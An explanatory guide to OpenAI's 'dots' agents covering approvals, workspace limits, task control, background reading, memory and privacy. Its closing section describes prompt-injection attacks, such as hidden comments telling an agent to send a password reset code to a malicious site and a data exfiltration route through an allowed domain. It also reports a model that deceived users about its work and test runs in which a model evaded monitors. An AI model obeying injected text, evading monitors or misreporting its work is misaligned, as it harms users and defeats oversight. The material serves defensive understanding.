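OpenAI has introduced stricter approval for some purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 13, 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details. The user has to approve each purchase and pass a security check each time. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build the wallet, and users keep their card rewards and protections for eligible disputes.

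Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the security check as Face ID, Apple's facial recognition, and says that the wallet pays with tokens instead of the card number. A dot can't complete this check for the user, even when the user clearly wants the item. The user also can't turn one approval into permission for later purchases, as "Always allow" does with an app.

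At launch, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use the wallet, and only through dots. Some purchases may fail because a shop's website blocks automated visitors or its payment system doesn't recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate. Plus subscribers, who weren't included in the November release, have to rely on the dot to ask before it pays and on any check their bank or card company adds.

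### Limits in a workspace

In a managed workspace, an employee's choices apply only within the limits an administrator has set. The administrator can decide whether members can install a plugin, whether they can use the app inside it, and which of the app's actions are available. OpenAI says Business administrators can turn an app on or off for the whole workspace, while Enterprise and Edu administrators can also restrict it to certain roles. If an administrator has blocked sending email through an app, an employee can't turn it back on by choosing a looser permission or approving a card.

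Blocking an app's live actions does not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT can find in content it has already synced from the app, so an administrator who wants to keep a folder away from a dot needs to check both live actions and synced content.

During the preview, according to OpenAI's setup page, employees could use dots only if an administrator had enabled them for their role. Since November 18, dots have been on by default, and an administrator who doesn't want them has to opt out.

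The new default does not loosen the restrictions on individual apps, but settings an administrator chose for a chatbot may now apply to an agent that works while its user is asleep. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026) notes that plugin marketplaces, which are plugin catalogues an administrator has imported, sync every day. The available plugins may therefore change without anyone at the company deciding to change them. An administrator who took no action in November has good reason to review the permitted apps and their actions.

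### Which limit prevails

OpenAI says that a saved approval for a connected app does not override workspace restrictions, provider permissions or safety protections. Similarly, "Allow low-risk actions" applies only when no other policy overrides it. Some actions that need the user's consent may therefore still be blocked after the user gives it.

The table applies the same principle to dots. OpenAI's app rules and Xcelcor's December report support most of the table, but its placement of Custom Rules and the pre-action check is an inference.

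| Limit | Who sets it | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's authorisation | The app's provider, and the user at sign-in | Make an action impossible through the app | Control the same action on a website |
| Workspace restrictions | The administrator | Block an app or some of its actions | Necessarily restrict synced copies |
| Actions left to the user | OpenAI | Make the user take over | Cover every action the user considers serious |
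| App permission level | The user, within workspace limits | Let an action run, require approval or lead to a refusal | Override the provider, the workspace or OpenAI's safeguards |
| Custom Rules | The user | Tell the dot to proceed or ask | Grant access that the dot doesn't have |
| Pre-action check | OpenAI | Review an action before it happens | Guarantee that the action is harmless |
| Approval | The user | Let one action run or stop it | Override the provider, the workspace or OpenAI's safeguards |

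An action generally has to pass all the limits that apply to it. If an employer has blocked an app, the user's "Allow all actions" setting for that app doesn't override the block. Even if the employer, the provider and the user's settings all permit a payment, the dot should still ask before making it.

### The television refund

In OpenAI's December example, the television is now $300 cheaper. To find out what the user paid, the dot needs the receipt, which is probably in their inbox. With "Always ask", the dot would have to request access to the mail before it could tell the user why the mail was worth reading, while "Allow read actions" lets it find the receipt by itself.

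The new price and the shop's price-match policy are on public web pages, so the cloud browser's rules for new websites apply. If the dot has never visited the shop's site, it may have to wait for approval. Reading the policy doesn't commit the user to anything, so the dot shouldn't need further approval unless a Custom Rule requires it.

The refund request is different because it goes to the shop in the user's name. If the shop takes requests by email, the dot has to send a message, which OpenAI gives as an example of an action that may need additional review. ChatGPT would ask the user first under "Allow read actions", and might ask or refuse under "Allow low-risk actions". If the shop uses an online form, the dot may first need the user to approve a saved login.

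In OpenAI's example, the dot starts the request once the user approves. Setting the mailbox to "Allow all actions" would not by itself make the dot ask for approval, so the question would have to come from a Custom Rule or another safeguard built into dots. A user who wants to be sure of seeing the message should keep the mailbox at "Allow read actions" and also write a rule about refunds.

The pre-action check should run before the dot sends the message. It might catch a wrong address or an unnecessary card number. But the user is in the best position to check the facts. For example, if the dot writes that the television is still in its box when it is already on the wall, only someone in the living room can see the mistake.

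Approval to start the request doesn't cover every step that may follow. The shop might ask for bank details, which are sensitive financial information, so the dot should ask the user again before sending them. The shop might also refuse to match the price but let the user return the television and buy it again at the lower price. The new purchase would need its own approval and, in ChatGPT Wallet, a security check. If the shop asked the user to reset their password, the user would have to do that themselves.

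The refund also moves money, but the shop makes the transfer, so OpenAI's rule that users must transfer money themselves would not prevent the dot from requesting the refund.

### Small actions that add up

The refund is a fairly easy case because one step clearly matters more than the rest. OpenAI's page on app permissions describes risk in terms of individual actions but does not explain how ChatGPT treats a long series of them.

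Suppose a user asks a dot to keep their inbox tidy and sets the email app to "Allow low-risk actions". Over a month, the dot archives 400 messages and marks them as read. Assume that ChatGPT classes each change as low-risk because the user can reverse it in a few seconds. In three of the messages, a letting agency asks whether the user wants to renew their lease. The user sees a clean inbox, misses the renewal deadline and loses the apartment.

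The dot has archived messages without sending, buying or deleting anything. The email provider and the app level both allow archiving, and it isn't one of OpenAI's reserved actions. A pre-action check of each message separately might find nothing wrong, and the user never saw a card because no action needed approval. The user can still restore the messages from the archive, but doing so after the deadline won't recover the apartment.

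A capable model might well recognise the agency's messages as important and leave them in the inbox, but the user would then be relying on the dot's good judgement rather than on a limit they had set. A dot that is right 99% of the time will still make about four mistakes in 400 messages.

Spending can add up in the same way. A dot could buy five items at $19 each without breaking the rule "Ask before any purchase over $20". OpenAI's design should still make the dot ask before each payment, and ChatGPT Wallet would require five security checks. The user would see every purchase but would have to notice the $95 total themselves.

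An "Always ask" rule would pause the tidying at every message, and few people would want to answer 400 requests. A better rule might be "Show me a list before you archive anything, and leave out messages that need a reply or mention a deadline." The user can then review the whole batch at once and look for names they recognise. For purchases, the rule could set a monthly spending limit as well as a limit for each item.

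These rules still rely on the dot to recognise a deadline or keep a correct running total. None of the four app levels limits the number of actions or their combined effect. For a firmer limit, the user could set up a filter with their email provider that forwards newsletters to a second account, and connect only that account to the dot. The letting agency's messages would then stay in an inbox that the dot can't reach.

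## Assigning, following and stopping tasks

A task is work the user has given the dot. It may be a single job, a scheduled job or a continuing responsibility. These differ mainly in how they end.

A single job, such as comparing two rental contracts, ends when the dot delivers a result. A scheduled job, such as summarizing household spending every Friday, runs only at times the user has chosen. A continuing responsibility has no natural end. In its December announcement, OpenAI gives the example of a dot that helps build a website for a side business and then will "keep looking for leads as your business grows". The dot decides when to look and what counts as a lead.

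Users may not notice when a one-time job becomes a continuing one. For example, OpenAI's setup page describes a presentation that the dot keeps updating. Someone who thinks the job ended when the slides arrived may be surprised to find different figures in them a week later. Adding "and then stop" to the request would prevent this.

Some repeated work doesn't need a dot. ChatGPT's ordinary scheduled tasks can check the web and connected apps up to once an hour and alert the user only when something changes. According to *ChatGPT Pulse Is Dying As Scheduled Tasks Become The New Hub*, a Scheduled page shows when each task will run next and lets the user pause, resume, edit or delete it. It is unclear whether schedules that the user arranges with a dot also appear there. A scheduled task is easier to keep track of for a plain alert, but a dot is more useful if the alert should lead to further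 work.

In October, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gave ChatGPT a good example of a standing instruction. In one sentence, he told it to check a GitHub repository every hour until the repository added the stable version of Python 3.15, a new release of the programming language, and then to tell him. The instruction specified where to look, how often, what to do and when to stop. It had no deadline, but it hardly needed one because he expected the release within days.

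### Giving a task and correcting it

As of December 4, OpenAI tells users to give the dot a goal and share the context. The dot can then make progress between conversations, while the user reviews its work, gives feedback or changes direction. In Tom's Guide's *Stop prompting ChatGPT*, Amanda Caswell calls this delegation and recommends giving the dot a job description instead of a prompt.

The dot can find some of the context in ChatGPT memory and connected apps, but not what the user has never written down. If the presentation is for a school board that rejected a similar plan last year, the user probably has to mention that rejection.

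It also helps to tell the dot whether to suggest next steps or complete them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at launch that a dot can do either. "Sort out the clash in the volunteer shifts" leaves that choice to the dot, while "Suggest new shifts and wait for my answer" asks only for suggestions.

A user can give feedback to correct a dot's work or change direction to alter its goal. OpenAI says a dot writing show notes and social posts from the same interview can carry the user's edits across the drafts. If the user corrects the guest's job title in the show notes, the posts should change as well. A mistaken correction would also spread, so the user still needs to read every draft before publishing it.

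In the Japanese edition of its launch post, OpenAI says that dots continuously learn from feedback what the user prefers and what quality of work they expect. A user who says "make it shorter" about one long report might therefore get shorter reports from then on. Adding "just this time" makes it clearer that the request applies only to that report. A correction that has to hold every time belongs in the Custom Rules, since a dot may not always follow a learned preference.

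At launch, OpenAI said that a dot can bring results back for the user to review. This suits a single job, which ends with a finished product to check. A continuing responsibility has no final version, so the user has to ask for regular reports to review. Approvals matter more when the work involves sending messages.

### The Activity view

On December 2, OpenAI announced an Activity view for dots. Ortiz reports that it shows what dots are doing in the background and lets users stop or redirect their tasks. Users can therefore step in without first asking a dot for an update.

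The view arrived with a new phone layout for Plus and Pro users that gives dots their own place in the bar at the bottom of the ChatGPT app, so that is the obvious place to look first. Ortiz does not say where the view is on the web or in the desktop app, or whether it reached them on the same day.

An earlier list, "Recent Activity," already showed some of a dot's work. Voorhees included a screenshot of it in his launch-week account, after what he called a busy day for his dot. He doesn't mention any way to stop a task from that list, so the controls may be the more important part of the December change.

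How useful the view is depends on how detailed its entries are, which Ortiz doesn't describe. From an entry like "Searched for apartments", a user could see that the dot is busy, but to judge the search they would also need to know which sites it opened, when it opened them and whether it sent anything. To test the level of detail, a user can ask the dot to check three public web pages, one of which doesn't exist, and then look for the failed visit in the view.

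Even a complete list of a dot's actions would leave out the reasons for them. In *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, Karo (2026) complained on October 29 that dots hide their reasoning, which could make it harder to learn from them. The complaint predates the Activity view, and Ortiz's description doesn't indicate that the view shows a dot's reasoning. For example, if a dot passes over a suitable apartment, the listing may not appear anywhere, and the user would have to ask the dot why it was missing. The dot's explanation may be wrong.

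### Several tasks in one conversation

A dot can have several tasks under way, but its user talks to it in one long conversation. In October, Voorhees found that different subjects got mixed together in that conversation. It synced across his devices, but ChatGPT's search didn't cover it, so he had to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day.

If an apartment search, a presentation and a refund are all in progress, "make it cheaper" or "forget about that one" could refer to more than one of them. The user can avoid most mix-ups by giving each task a short name and using it in every instruction. The Activity view should be safer than the conversation for stopping or redirecting a task, because the user can pick the task from the screen.

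Users can move work out of the main conversation. When an idea grew into a full project, Voorhees moved it to a separate thread in Codex and left the dot to manage it. He did this a couple of times and found that it reliably reduced traffic in the main conversation. He also put some of the dot's written work into documents in ChatGPT Space, a shared work area that he found a bit buggy.

Separate threads make each project easier to read, but they also give the user more places to check. The daily limit on a Plus subscription still applies, so an hourly search for listings could use up capacity that the user would rather keep for the presentation.

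Voorhees would prefer several dots, with a head dot to coordinate them. OpenAI doesn't currently allow this, so users can't separate private and work tasks by giving them to different dots in the same account.

### Stopping a task or the whole dot

The user can stop a single task in the Activity view and leave the others running, or pause the dot to halt everything. OpenAI says the user can pause it "at any time". Pausing is the better first response when something has gone wrong and the user can't yet tell which task caused it. Pausing probably keeps the dot's data, because OpenAI also pauses the dots of subscribers who move to an account that doesn't support them.

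A user can pause a dot at any time, but its work may not stop at once. If the dot has sent 12 of 20 invitations when the user pauses it, at best the other eight stay unsent. The dot may finish its current step and send a thirteenth. It is unclear how quickly a pause takes effect, or whether it also stops a Codex thread that the dot started. After pausing, the user should open any such threads and stop them separately.

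Stopping a dot also doesn't recall the 12 invitations. Recipients may still reply or turn up, and a paused dot can't write to them. The user has to either let the dot send a correction before pausing it or write to the recipients personally. If there is no emergency, the user can first ask the dot for a list of everyone it has contacted and everything it has agreed to.

Stopping a task doesn't sign the dot out of any website. A dot that resumes work a month later may still have access to the accounts it was using, unless the user has cleared the cookies.

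Deleting a dot is a bigger step, and its effects are harder to predict. Ortiz's account of the December controls covers stopping and redirecting tasks but not deletion. OpenAI's *Dots privacy, security, and safety FAQs* page covers what a dot can access and how it uses and protects information. Before deleting a dot, users may want to check that page and the setup page for the current rules, particularly on whether the dot's files and memories are deleted too.

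According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account in the ChatGPT iOS app?*, when someone deletes their entire account, the company deletes their data within 30 days, though it may keep a limited set for longer where the law requires or permits this. The same 30-day limit may not apply when someone deletes only a dot.

Someone who deletes their account to get rid of a dot also permanently loses access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services and can't open a new account with the same email address. If they subscribed through Apple's App Store, they have to cancel the subscription there or Apple will keep charging them. Neither kind of deletion would remove emails in other people's inboxes or files the dot saved in an outside service.

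### An apartment search from start to finish

The everyday jobs in OpenAI's December announcement include watching several websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Suppose a Plus subscriber in Chicago writes, "Find me a two-bedroom apartment for under $1,800." The dot could reasonably include one listed at $1,750 a month, even if $150 in compulsory monthly fees brings the total to $1,900. It could also take "find" to include writing to rental agents. The subscriber hasn't said how often the dot should report or when it should stop looking.

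A fuller instruction would be:

> Look for two-bedroom apartments to rent in Lakeview or Logan Square for $1,800 a month or less, including heating and compulsory fees. Check the four sites I've listed at 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. Don't contact anyone or fill in any forms. At 6 p.m. each day, send me the new matches, or tell me there were none and list any site you couldn't open. Stop on January 31 or when I tell you I've signed a lease, whichever comes first.

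The scope sets where the dot looks, what it counts in the price and which actions it leaves out. It also limits the dot to eight site checks a day, because it covers four sites at two set times. Checking the same sites every hour would take 96 checks a day, which might use up a good part of the daily limit on Plus.

The daily report matters most on days when the dot finds nothing. Without it, a week of silence could mean that no apartment met the criteria, that a site had blocked the cloud browser, that the dot had reached its daily limit, or that it was waiting for an approval the user hadn't seen. In a market where apartments go within hours, the user might add an immediate alert for good matches and keep the evening report to check that the search is still working.

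The first report contains nine apartments, two of which don't include heating. The user replies, "Apartment search: leave out listings that don't state the heating cost." This is feedback, because the goal is the same. After two weeks with few matches, the user raises the limit to $1,950 and drops Lakeview, which changes the direction of the search. By now, the original instruction is far up a conversation that also covers a presentation and a refund. The user can quickly check whether the dot has kept the ban on contacting people by asking it to repeat the full instruction with the changes.

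Then a promising apartment appears, and the user allows the dot to ask its agent, and no one else, for a viewing on Saturday. The agent offers a time and asks for a $50 application fee. Permission to arrange a viewing doesn't cover the fee. If the dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which Ortiz reports is now opening to Plus subscribers in the United States, the user still has to approve the payment.

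On January 18, the user signs a lease. Before ending the search, they ask the dot which viewings are still in the calendar and whether it has set up any email alerts on the property sites. The dot cancels two viewings, and the user turns off the alerts, which would continue even after the task stopped. The user then stops the search in the Activity view, clears the cookies for any property site where the dot signed in, and looks at the view again the next evening to confirm that the 5 p.m. check didn't run.

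If the user had forgotten all this while moving, the search should still have ended on January 31. The original one-line request didn't rule out arranging viewings, so with that request the dot might have kept searching into the spring and arranged viewings for someone who already had an apartment.

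## What a dot does without being asked

The user asked for the Chicago apartment search, but a dot can also start work unprompted, which OpenAI describes as being "proactive". That word covers four steps that affect the user in very different ways. The dot may notice something, such as a bill that has gone up, or prepare work, such as a comparison of cheaper offers. It may also propose an action or take one, for example by writing to a company in the user's name.

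A dot can stop at any of these steps and still have acted on its own initiative. For example, it might read 200 emails overnight and find nothing worth mentioning, so its user sees no result.

### The internet bill

In its December announcement, OpenAI says a dot will save its user money by "catching an unexpected increase in your internet bill" and looking for a better deal. An example would be a monthly emailed bill that rises from $60 to $75.

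| Step | What the dot does | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reads the new bill and compares it with the last one | The user's, given earlier by connecting the mailbox |
| Preparing | Looks up other offers and the notice period in the current contract | Often nobody's, though the cloud browser may ask before it opens a new site |
| Proposing | Tells the user about the increase and suggests a cheaper offer | Nobody's |
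| Acting | Asks the provider for a discount or orders a new connection | The user's, and the account holder's if that is someone else |

In OpenAI's internet example, the dot goes no further than searching for a better deal, and nothing in it suggests that a dot will switch providers by itself. In the television refund example on the same list, the dot does act, but only after the user approves.

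Users can easily forget that they agreed to let the dot notice things in their connected apps. For example, a user might connect their mailbox in October so the dot can find a flight confirmation, and the same connection lets it read the internet bill in December. If the internet contract is in a flatmate's name, the dot can act with only the user's approval, but the provider needs to hear from the flatmate, who may be happy with the current service.

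Approval comes just before the dot acts, but the user's decision depends on what the dot has prepared. Suppose it finds an offer for $50 a month and reports a saving of $300 a year. If the price rises to $80 after six months, the user saves only $120 in the first year. They could catch this by asking for the total cost of the contract.

The sites a dot checks also affect which offers it finds. OpenAI's British partners include the price comparison site MoneySuperMarket and retailers such as Tesco and John Lewis, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today*. A partnership may make a comparison run more smoothly, but the cheapest offer could be on a site the dot never opened. The user can ask which sites it checked.

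OpenAI's earlier proactive feature, ChatGPT Pulse, mostly picked out and prepared information for the user. OpenAI described it as personalised research and regular updates, and said future systems would also take helpful actions "based on your direction". For a dot, that direction may be a goal the user set weeks ago.

### Reading in the background

When the user isn't working with the dot, it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading connected apps with read-only tools, according to OpenAI's launch material, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). OpenAI calls this proactive research. Reynar likes the idea of agents that don't wait for a request, and his company, this+that, has its own workplace automation product.

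In *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, published on September 30, Southern (2026) similarly reported, based on OpenAI's help pages, that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. This activity is read-only.

A read-only tool can open an email or a calendar entry but can't send, change or delete anything, so background reading alone shouldn't lead to a cancelled appointment or a reply to a client. But the limit doesn't reduce how much the dot reads, and the wording Reynar quotes makes no exception for private messages.

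It is unclear how often a dot checks its connected apps. At OpenAI, dots "immediately start investigating" when a bug appears in Slack, so some react quickly. These may be specialist dots, which OpenAI offers to organisations. A personal dot on Plus has a daily limit on its work and may check less often. It is also unclear whether background reading counts towards that limit.

The read-only limit applies to the research, but not to every later step. In another example that Reynar quotes, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Sending the invoice required tools that can do more than read.

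The effect of a draft also depends on where the dot saves it. A draft invoice on the dot's cloud computer affects nobody else, but one in the user's accounting app changes that app's records and may use up the next invoice number. If the app's permission level applies to dots, it should determine whether the dot has to ask before saving the draft. Keverenge reported at launch that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, which doesn't settle whether they also ask before minor ones.

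### Narrowing initiative or turning it off

It is also unclear whether a dot's initiative has a separate on/off setting. According to OpenAI's setup page as of December 4, users choose what a dot can do on its own. This could include a setting for background research, or it could refer only to permissions and Custom Rules. Users who want a separate setting can check the dot's profile. Until they find one, it is safer to assume that the dot may look for ways to help in every connected app.

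According to OpenAI's help pages, tasks that start when something happens in a connected app have a separate setting, which is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users set up these tasks in advance, so the setting probably doesn't affect what a dot starts by itself.

The known controls affect different steps. Disconnecting an app stops the dot from noticing anything new through it. "Always ask" should stop the dot from reading an app without a request, if the app levels apply to dots. Pausing the dot stops unrequested work, but it also stops the apartment search and everything else the user has assigned.

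A user can try to stop a dot from acting on most of what it notices, while still hearing about it, by adding a Custom Rule: "If you notice something I haven't asked about, tell me in one sentence and do nothing else until I answer." The dot would then let the user decide whether they want a comparison of internet offers instead of preparing one in advance. A second rule could ask the dot to save its suggestions for Friday unless a deadline falls sooner.

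Someone who turns off the dot's text notifications will get fewer interruptions, but the dot may keep reading as before.

To test a setting, a user can email themselves a fake notice, such as one from a dentist moving an appointment to a time when they are already busy. If the dot mentions the clash, it is still reading the mailbox. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the dot may have read the notice and decided it wasn't worth raising.

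### What the dot remembers

A dot compares new information with what it remembers about the user, and this memory also affects which discoveries it treats as worth mentioning. It needs a record of what the user used to pay to recognize an unexpected price increase, and a cheaper flight to Lisbon matters only if the user wants to go there.

A new dot starts with the user's ChatGPT memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the possible sources of that memory vary by plan and region and include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's ChatGPT Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A dot may therefore have information from an inbox before the user has let it open that inbox.

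ChatGPT puts some of these memories together in the background, a process OpenAI calls dreaming. In June 2026, OpenAI said users could review them on a summary page, correct or dismiss details, and give instructions on which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. OpenAI introduced the page before dots existed, and it is unclear whether those instructions also apply to a dot's suggestions.

The summary also has gaps. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reported on June 18 that the profile can include things the user never typed and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. The article is about ChatGPT's memory, which a dot inherits.

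A dot also learns from feedback, so the user's answer to one suggestion can affect later ones. If a user rejects the internet offer with "not worth the hassle", the dot might stop suggesting new providers, or it might stop mentioning bills altogether. A more specific answer is safer, such as "Keep telling me about increases, but only look for another provider if I'd save at least $200 a year."

Mistakes in a dot's memory are hard to trace because, as Xcelcor reported on December 3, users can't view or delete individual entries. Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT about apartments in Denver for a friend, and their dot now assumes the user is moving and advises them to let their internet contract lapse. The user can correct the entry in ChatGPT's memory summary, if it appears there, but the dot may have its own version.

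The user can still tell the dot it is wrong and ask what else it believes about the move. The answer may help, but it isn't a full list of what the dot remembers. If the Denver idea comes back a month later, the user won't be able to tell whether the dot kept the old memory or drew the same conclusion again.

### What early testers found

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot that he named Kicker. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), newsroomamerica.com's summary of his article, describes his testing as limited but does not say how long it lasted. The summary appeared on the evening of September 29, the day of the launch, so Newton had either early access or only a few hours to test the dot.

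Kicker declined a radio show's request because it conflicted with Newton's schedule, and it answered a bookkeeper's questions. It drafted a meeting agenda from a transcript and an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. To help with an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. With Newton's permission, it emailed his speaking agent about a scheduling conflict. Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work and required 15 minutes of his own effort.

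The summary mentions permission only for the email to the speaking agent. It is unclear whether Newton also approved the decision to turn down the radio show, and he might have preferred to move the other appointment. It is also unclear which jobs he assigned and which Kicker began by itself, so his test is better evidence of the dot's competence than of its initiative.

According to the same summary, OpenAI had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI executives stressed that dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned. False reports would be a particular problem with unrequested work, because the user has no request to check them against.

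Graham Barlow tried a dot for TechRadar and published his article on December 2, the day dots reached Plus and Pro subscribers in the UK. According to the headline, his dot had already spotted something he had "completely missed". Barlow was impressed and surprised. He found that dots work best once the user has connected email and a calendar (he used Google's), which makes sense because a dot needs information to read before it can notice much. It is unclear how long he tested the dot, but he must have had access before the public rollout in the UK.

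Newton's account is good evidence that a dot could do useful office work at launch, and Barlow's that one could find something its user had overlooked, but a single user's test can't show how often this happens. Even if Newton's six jobs were typical and the dot did them all flawlessly, its failure rate could still be high, since a dot that fails at almost 40% of its jobs would get six in a row right about one time in 20. Journalists also have busy inboxes and practice in giving instructions, so other users may get less from a dot.

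Tests like these are also likely to overstate how well a dot notices things. Testers see and report the scheduling conflicts it catches, but they learn that it missed an invoice only by going through the inbox themselves. In a fairer test, the tester would list in advance everything in the inbox that deserved attention, and would also count the dot's useless suggestions.

A user can do this on a small scale by checking their inbox as usual for two weeks and noting each matter that needs action. They can then compare their notes with what the dot raised. If the dot found nine of 12 matters, it is useful as a second check but isn't ready to replace the user's own.

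### A private message from someone else

Suppose the user's sister writes that she is having an operation on the 14th and asks the user not to tell their mother yet. The user has promised to have lunch with their mother that day. While reading in the background, the dot detects the clash and drafts a message: "Hi Mum, could we move lunch to the 15th? I'd like to be with Anna for her operation." The draft is considerate and accurate, but it reveals the operation. On a busy morning, the user glances at it, sees that it solves the scheduling problem and approves it.

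The dot stayed within every setting. The user had connected the mailbox, and the dot only read messages during its background research and sent nothing without approval. A pre-action check that included the sister's email might have caught the mistake, but one that covered only a friendly note to a parent probably wouldn't have. The user is partly to blame for approving the message, but they would probably have remembered the secret if they had written the message themselves.

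The dot would do better to tell only the user about the clash and draft a message that gives no reason. A capable model may well do this when the sister has asked for secrecy. This is harder when she hasn't, because people often assume that a brother or sister will know what to keep quiet.

Human assistants have always read other people's letters, and someone who writes to a company director may expect a secretary to see the message, but few people expect that when they write to a relative. Still, a dot that ignored every private message would have missed the clash, and the user might not have noticed it until the morning of the operation.

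A Custom Rule can keep most of the benefit: "If you use something another person told me, discuss it only with me, and leave it out of messages to anyone else." The dot still has to recognise where its information came from, which may be difficult once a detail is in its memory. The user needs a separate, unconnected mailbox for correspondence that the dot should never use.

Even if the user rejects the draft, the dot may remember the operation and bring it up in March, when the user asks for help with a toast for their mother's birthday. The user can't find and delete that memory, but they can tell the dot never to mention the subject. The sister can't do either, and she may not know that the user has a dot.

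## Instructions hidden in pages, emails and files

The sister's message was honest, but a dot also reads text from strangers, some of whom may want to misuse the dot. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will read and follow them. The attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, not the user's password or access to their ChatGPT account.

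The attack can work because the user's request, OpenAI's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text. Developers label where the text comes from and train the model to give some sources more weight than others, but the model can still follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

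On its help page for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant for a group dinner and asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent finds a comment telling it to get a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website.

The user let the agent read their email only to plan the dinner. If the agent obeys the comment, it uses that access for a stranger, who may then be able to take over one of the user's accounts. OpenAI's rule that users must change passwords themselves wouldn't help, because the stranger would be the one changing the password.

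An attack can use false information instead of an order. In another example from OpenAI, a misleading email leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. A dot can't ignore every request it reads, so it has to judge whether each one fits what its user wanted. If a landlord emails a form to sign by Friday and the user has asked the dot to handle the lease renewal, the dot should prepare the form.

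### Why a dot is more exposed than a chat

In a chat with no apps or web access, most of the text comes from the user, and the worst result is usually a bad answer. A dot may read an inbox that anyone with the address can write to, and public pages where strangers post listings and comments. It also keeps reading between conversations, when the user hasn't asked for anything.

A successful attack on a dot can also do more harm because the dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires. A malicious comment it reads during an apartment search could lead it to misuse a shop account it opened last week. OpenAI warned in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. The same applies to a dot with access to someone's email, calendar and shopping accounts.

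Someone watching the dinner search might stop the agent after seeing it open an email about a password reset. At 3 a.m., nobody is likely to notice, and the restaurant booking may look normal in the morning. A dot uses read-only tools for background research, which should prevent it from sending anything at that point, but it could remember a false claim, such as a plumber's "new" bank details, and rely on it later.

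### What each defence does

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and resist prompt injections. It built GPT-Red, an AI model that attacks other models, and used the prompt injections GPT-Red generated to train GPT-5.6. It continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. An automated attacker can produce far more training examples than human testers can, but the training may work less well against attacks unlike GPT-Red's.

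According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, the company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to dots, and the most urgent alerts page its security team. When testers had the model try to evade the monitors, it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alerts. A more sensitive monitor that could see the full record of the model's work caught nearly every attempt.

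A second model, Auto-review, can block certain commands before they run, and the pre-action check may be based on it. OpenAI tested it on 180 records of work by employees' dots, each edited to include an action the user hadn't allowed. It did well overall but slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. A convincing fake email can create this kind of doubt.

The isolated workspace limits the damage. If a malicious file leads a dot to run a harmful program, the program runs on the cloud computer, not the user's laptop. Isolation doesn't protect a connected inbox, though, because the dot can reach it from the cloud computer. A user who links their Mac also gives up some of this protection.

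Site restrictions make it harder to send out stolen information. A web address can contain private details, which the site's owner receives when an agent opens the link. OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address appears in an independent index of public web pages before an agent opens it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI describes this check for its agents in general and doesn't mention dots specifically.

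Information can still leave through an approved site. The security company PromptArmor showed this with an attack on Anthropic's agent Cowork. VentureBeat reports that the attack sent private data out through one of Anthropic's own web domains, which Cowork's restrictions allowed.

The last defence is to ask the user before a consequential action. In the dinner example, an approval card would give the user a chance to notice that the agent was about to send a reset code to an unfamiliar website. But the card appears only if the dot or another safeguard flags the action as needing approval.

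In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, instructions on when to ask for approval reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. Its rate of data leaks hardly changed, at 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them. The tests used ambiguous requests and complicated permissions and did not specifically test prompt injection, but they suggest that approval may protect a user's money better than their private information.

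In a help-page passage that Xcelcor quoted on December 3, OpenAI says these defences reduce the risk of an unwanted action, "but they do not eliminate it."

### How GPT-6 Astra performed in tests

OpenAI's published results cover GPT-6 Astra, which powered dots at launch and may still do so. The table combines tests of the model with tests of dots themselves, all from the GPT-6 Astra system card. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison.

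| Test | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model against GPT-Red | Automated attacks hidden in material the agent reads | 0.21%, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model against Gray Swan's attacks | 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer | 8.5% estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
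| Dots with a flood of emails | 100 runs, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks | None in 16,600 attack emails |
| Dots with one improving email | 100 series in which GPT-Red rewrote an email after seeing how the dot responded | None in 2,638 attempts |
| Dots with misleading notifications | Notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or improper actions | None in 151 tasks |

The email tests are the most relevant to users. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the dot's rules on when to ask, a description of its tools and the context of its task, information a real attacker might not have. GPT-Red used realistic sender identities to try to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. In the records OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held off on the risky action and told or asked the user.

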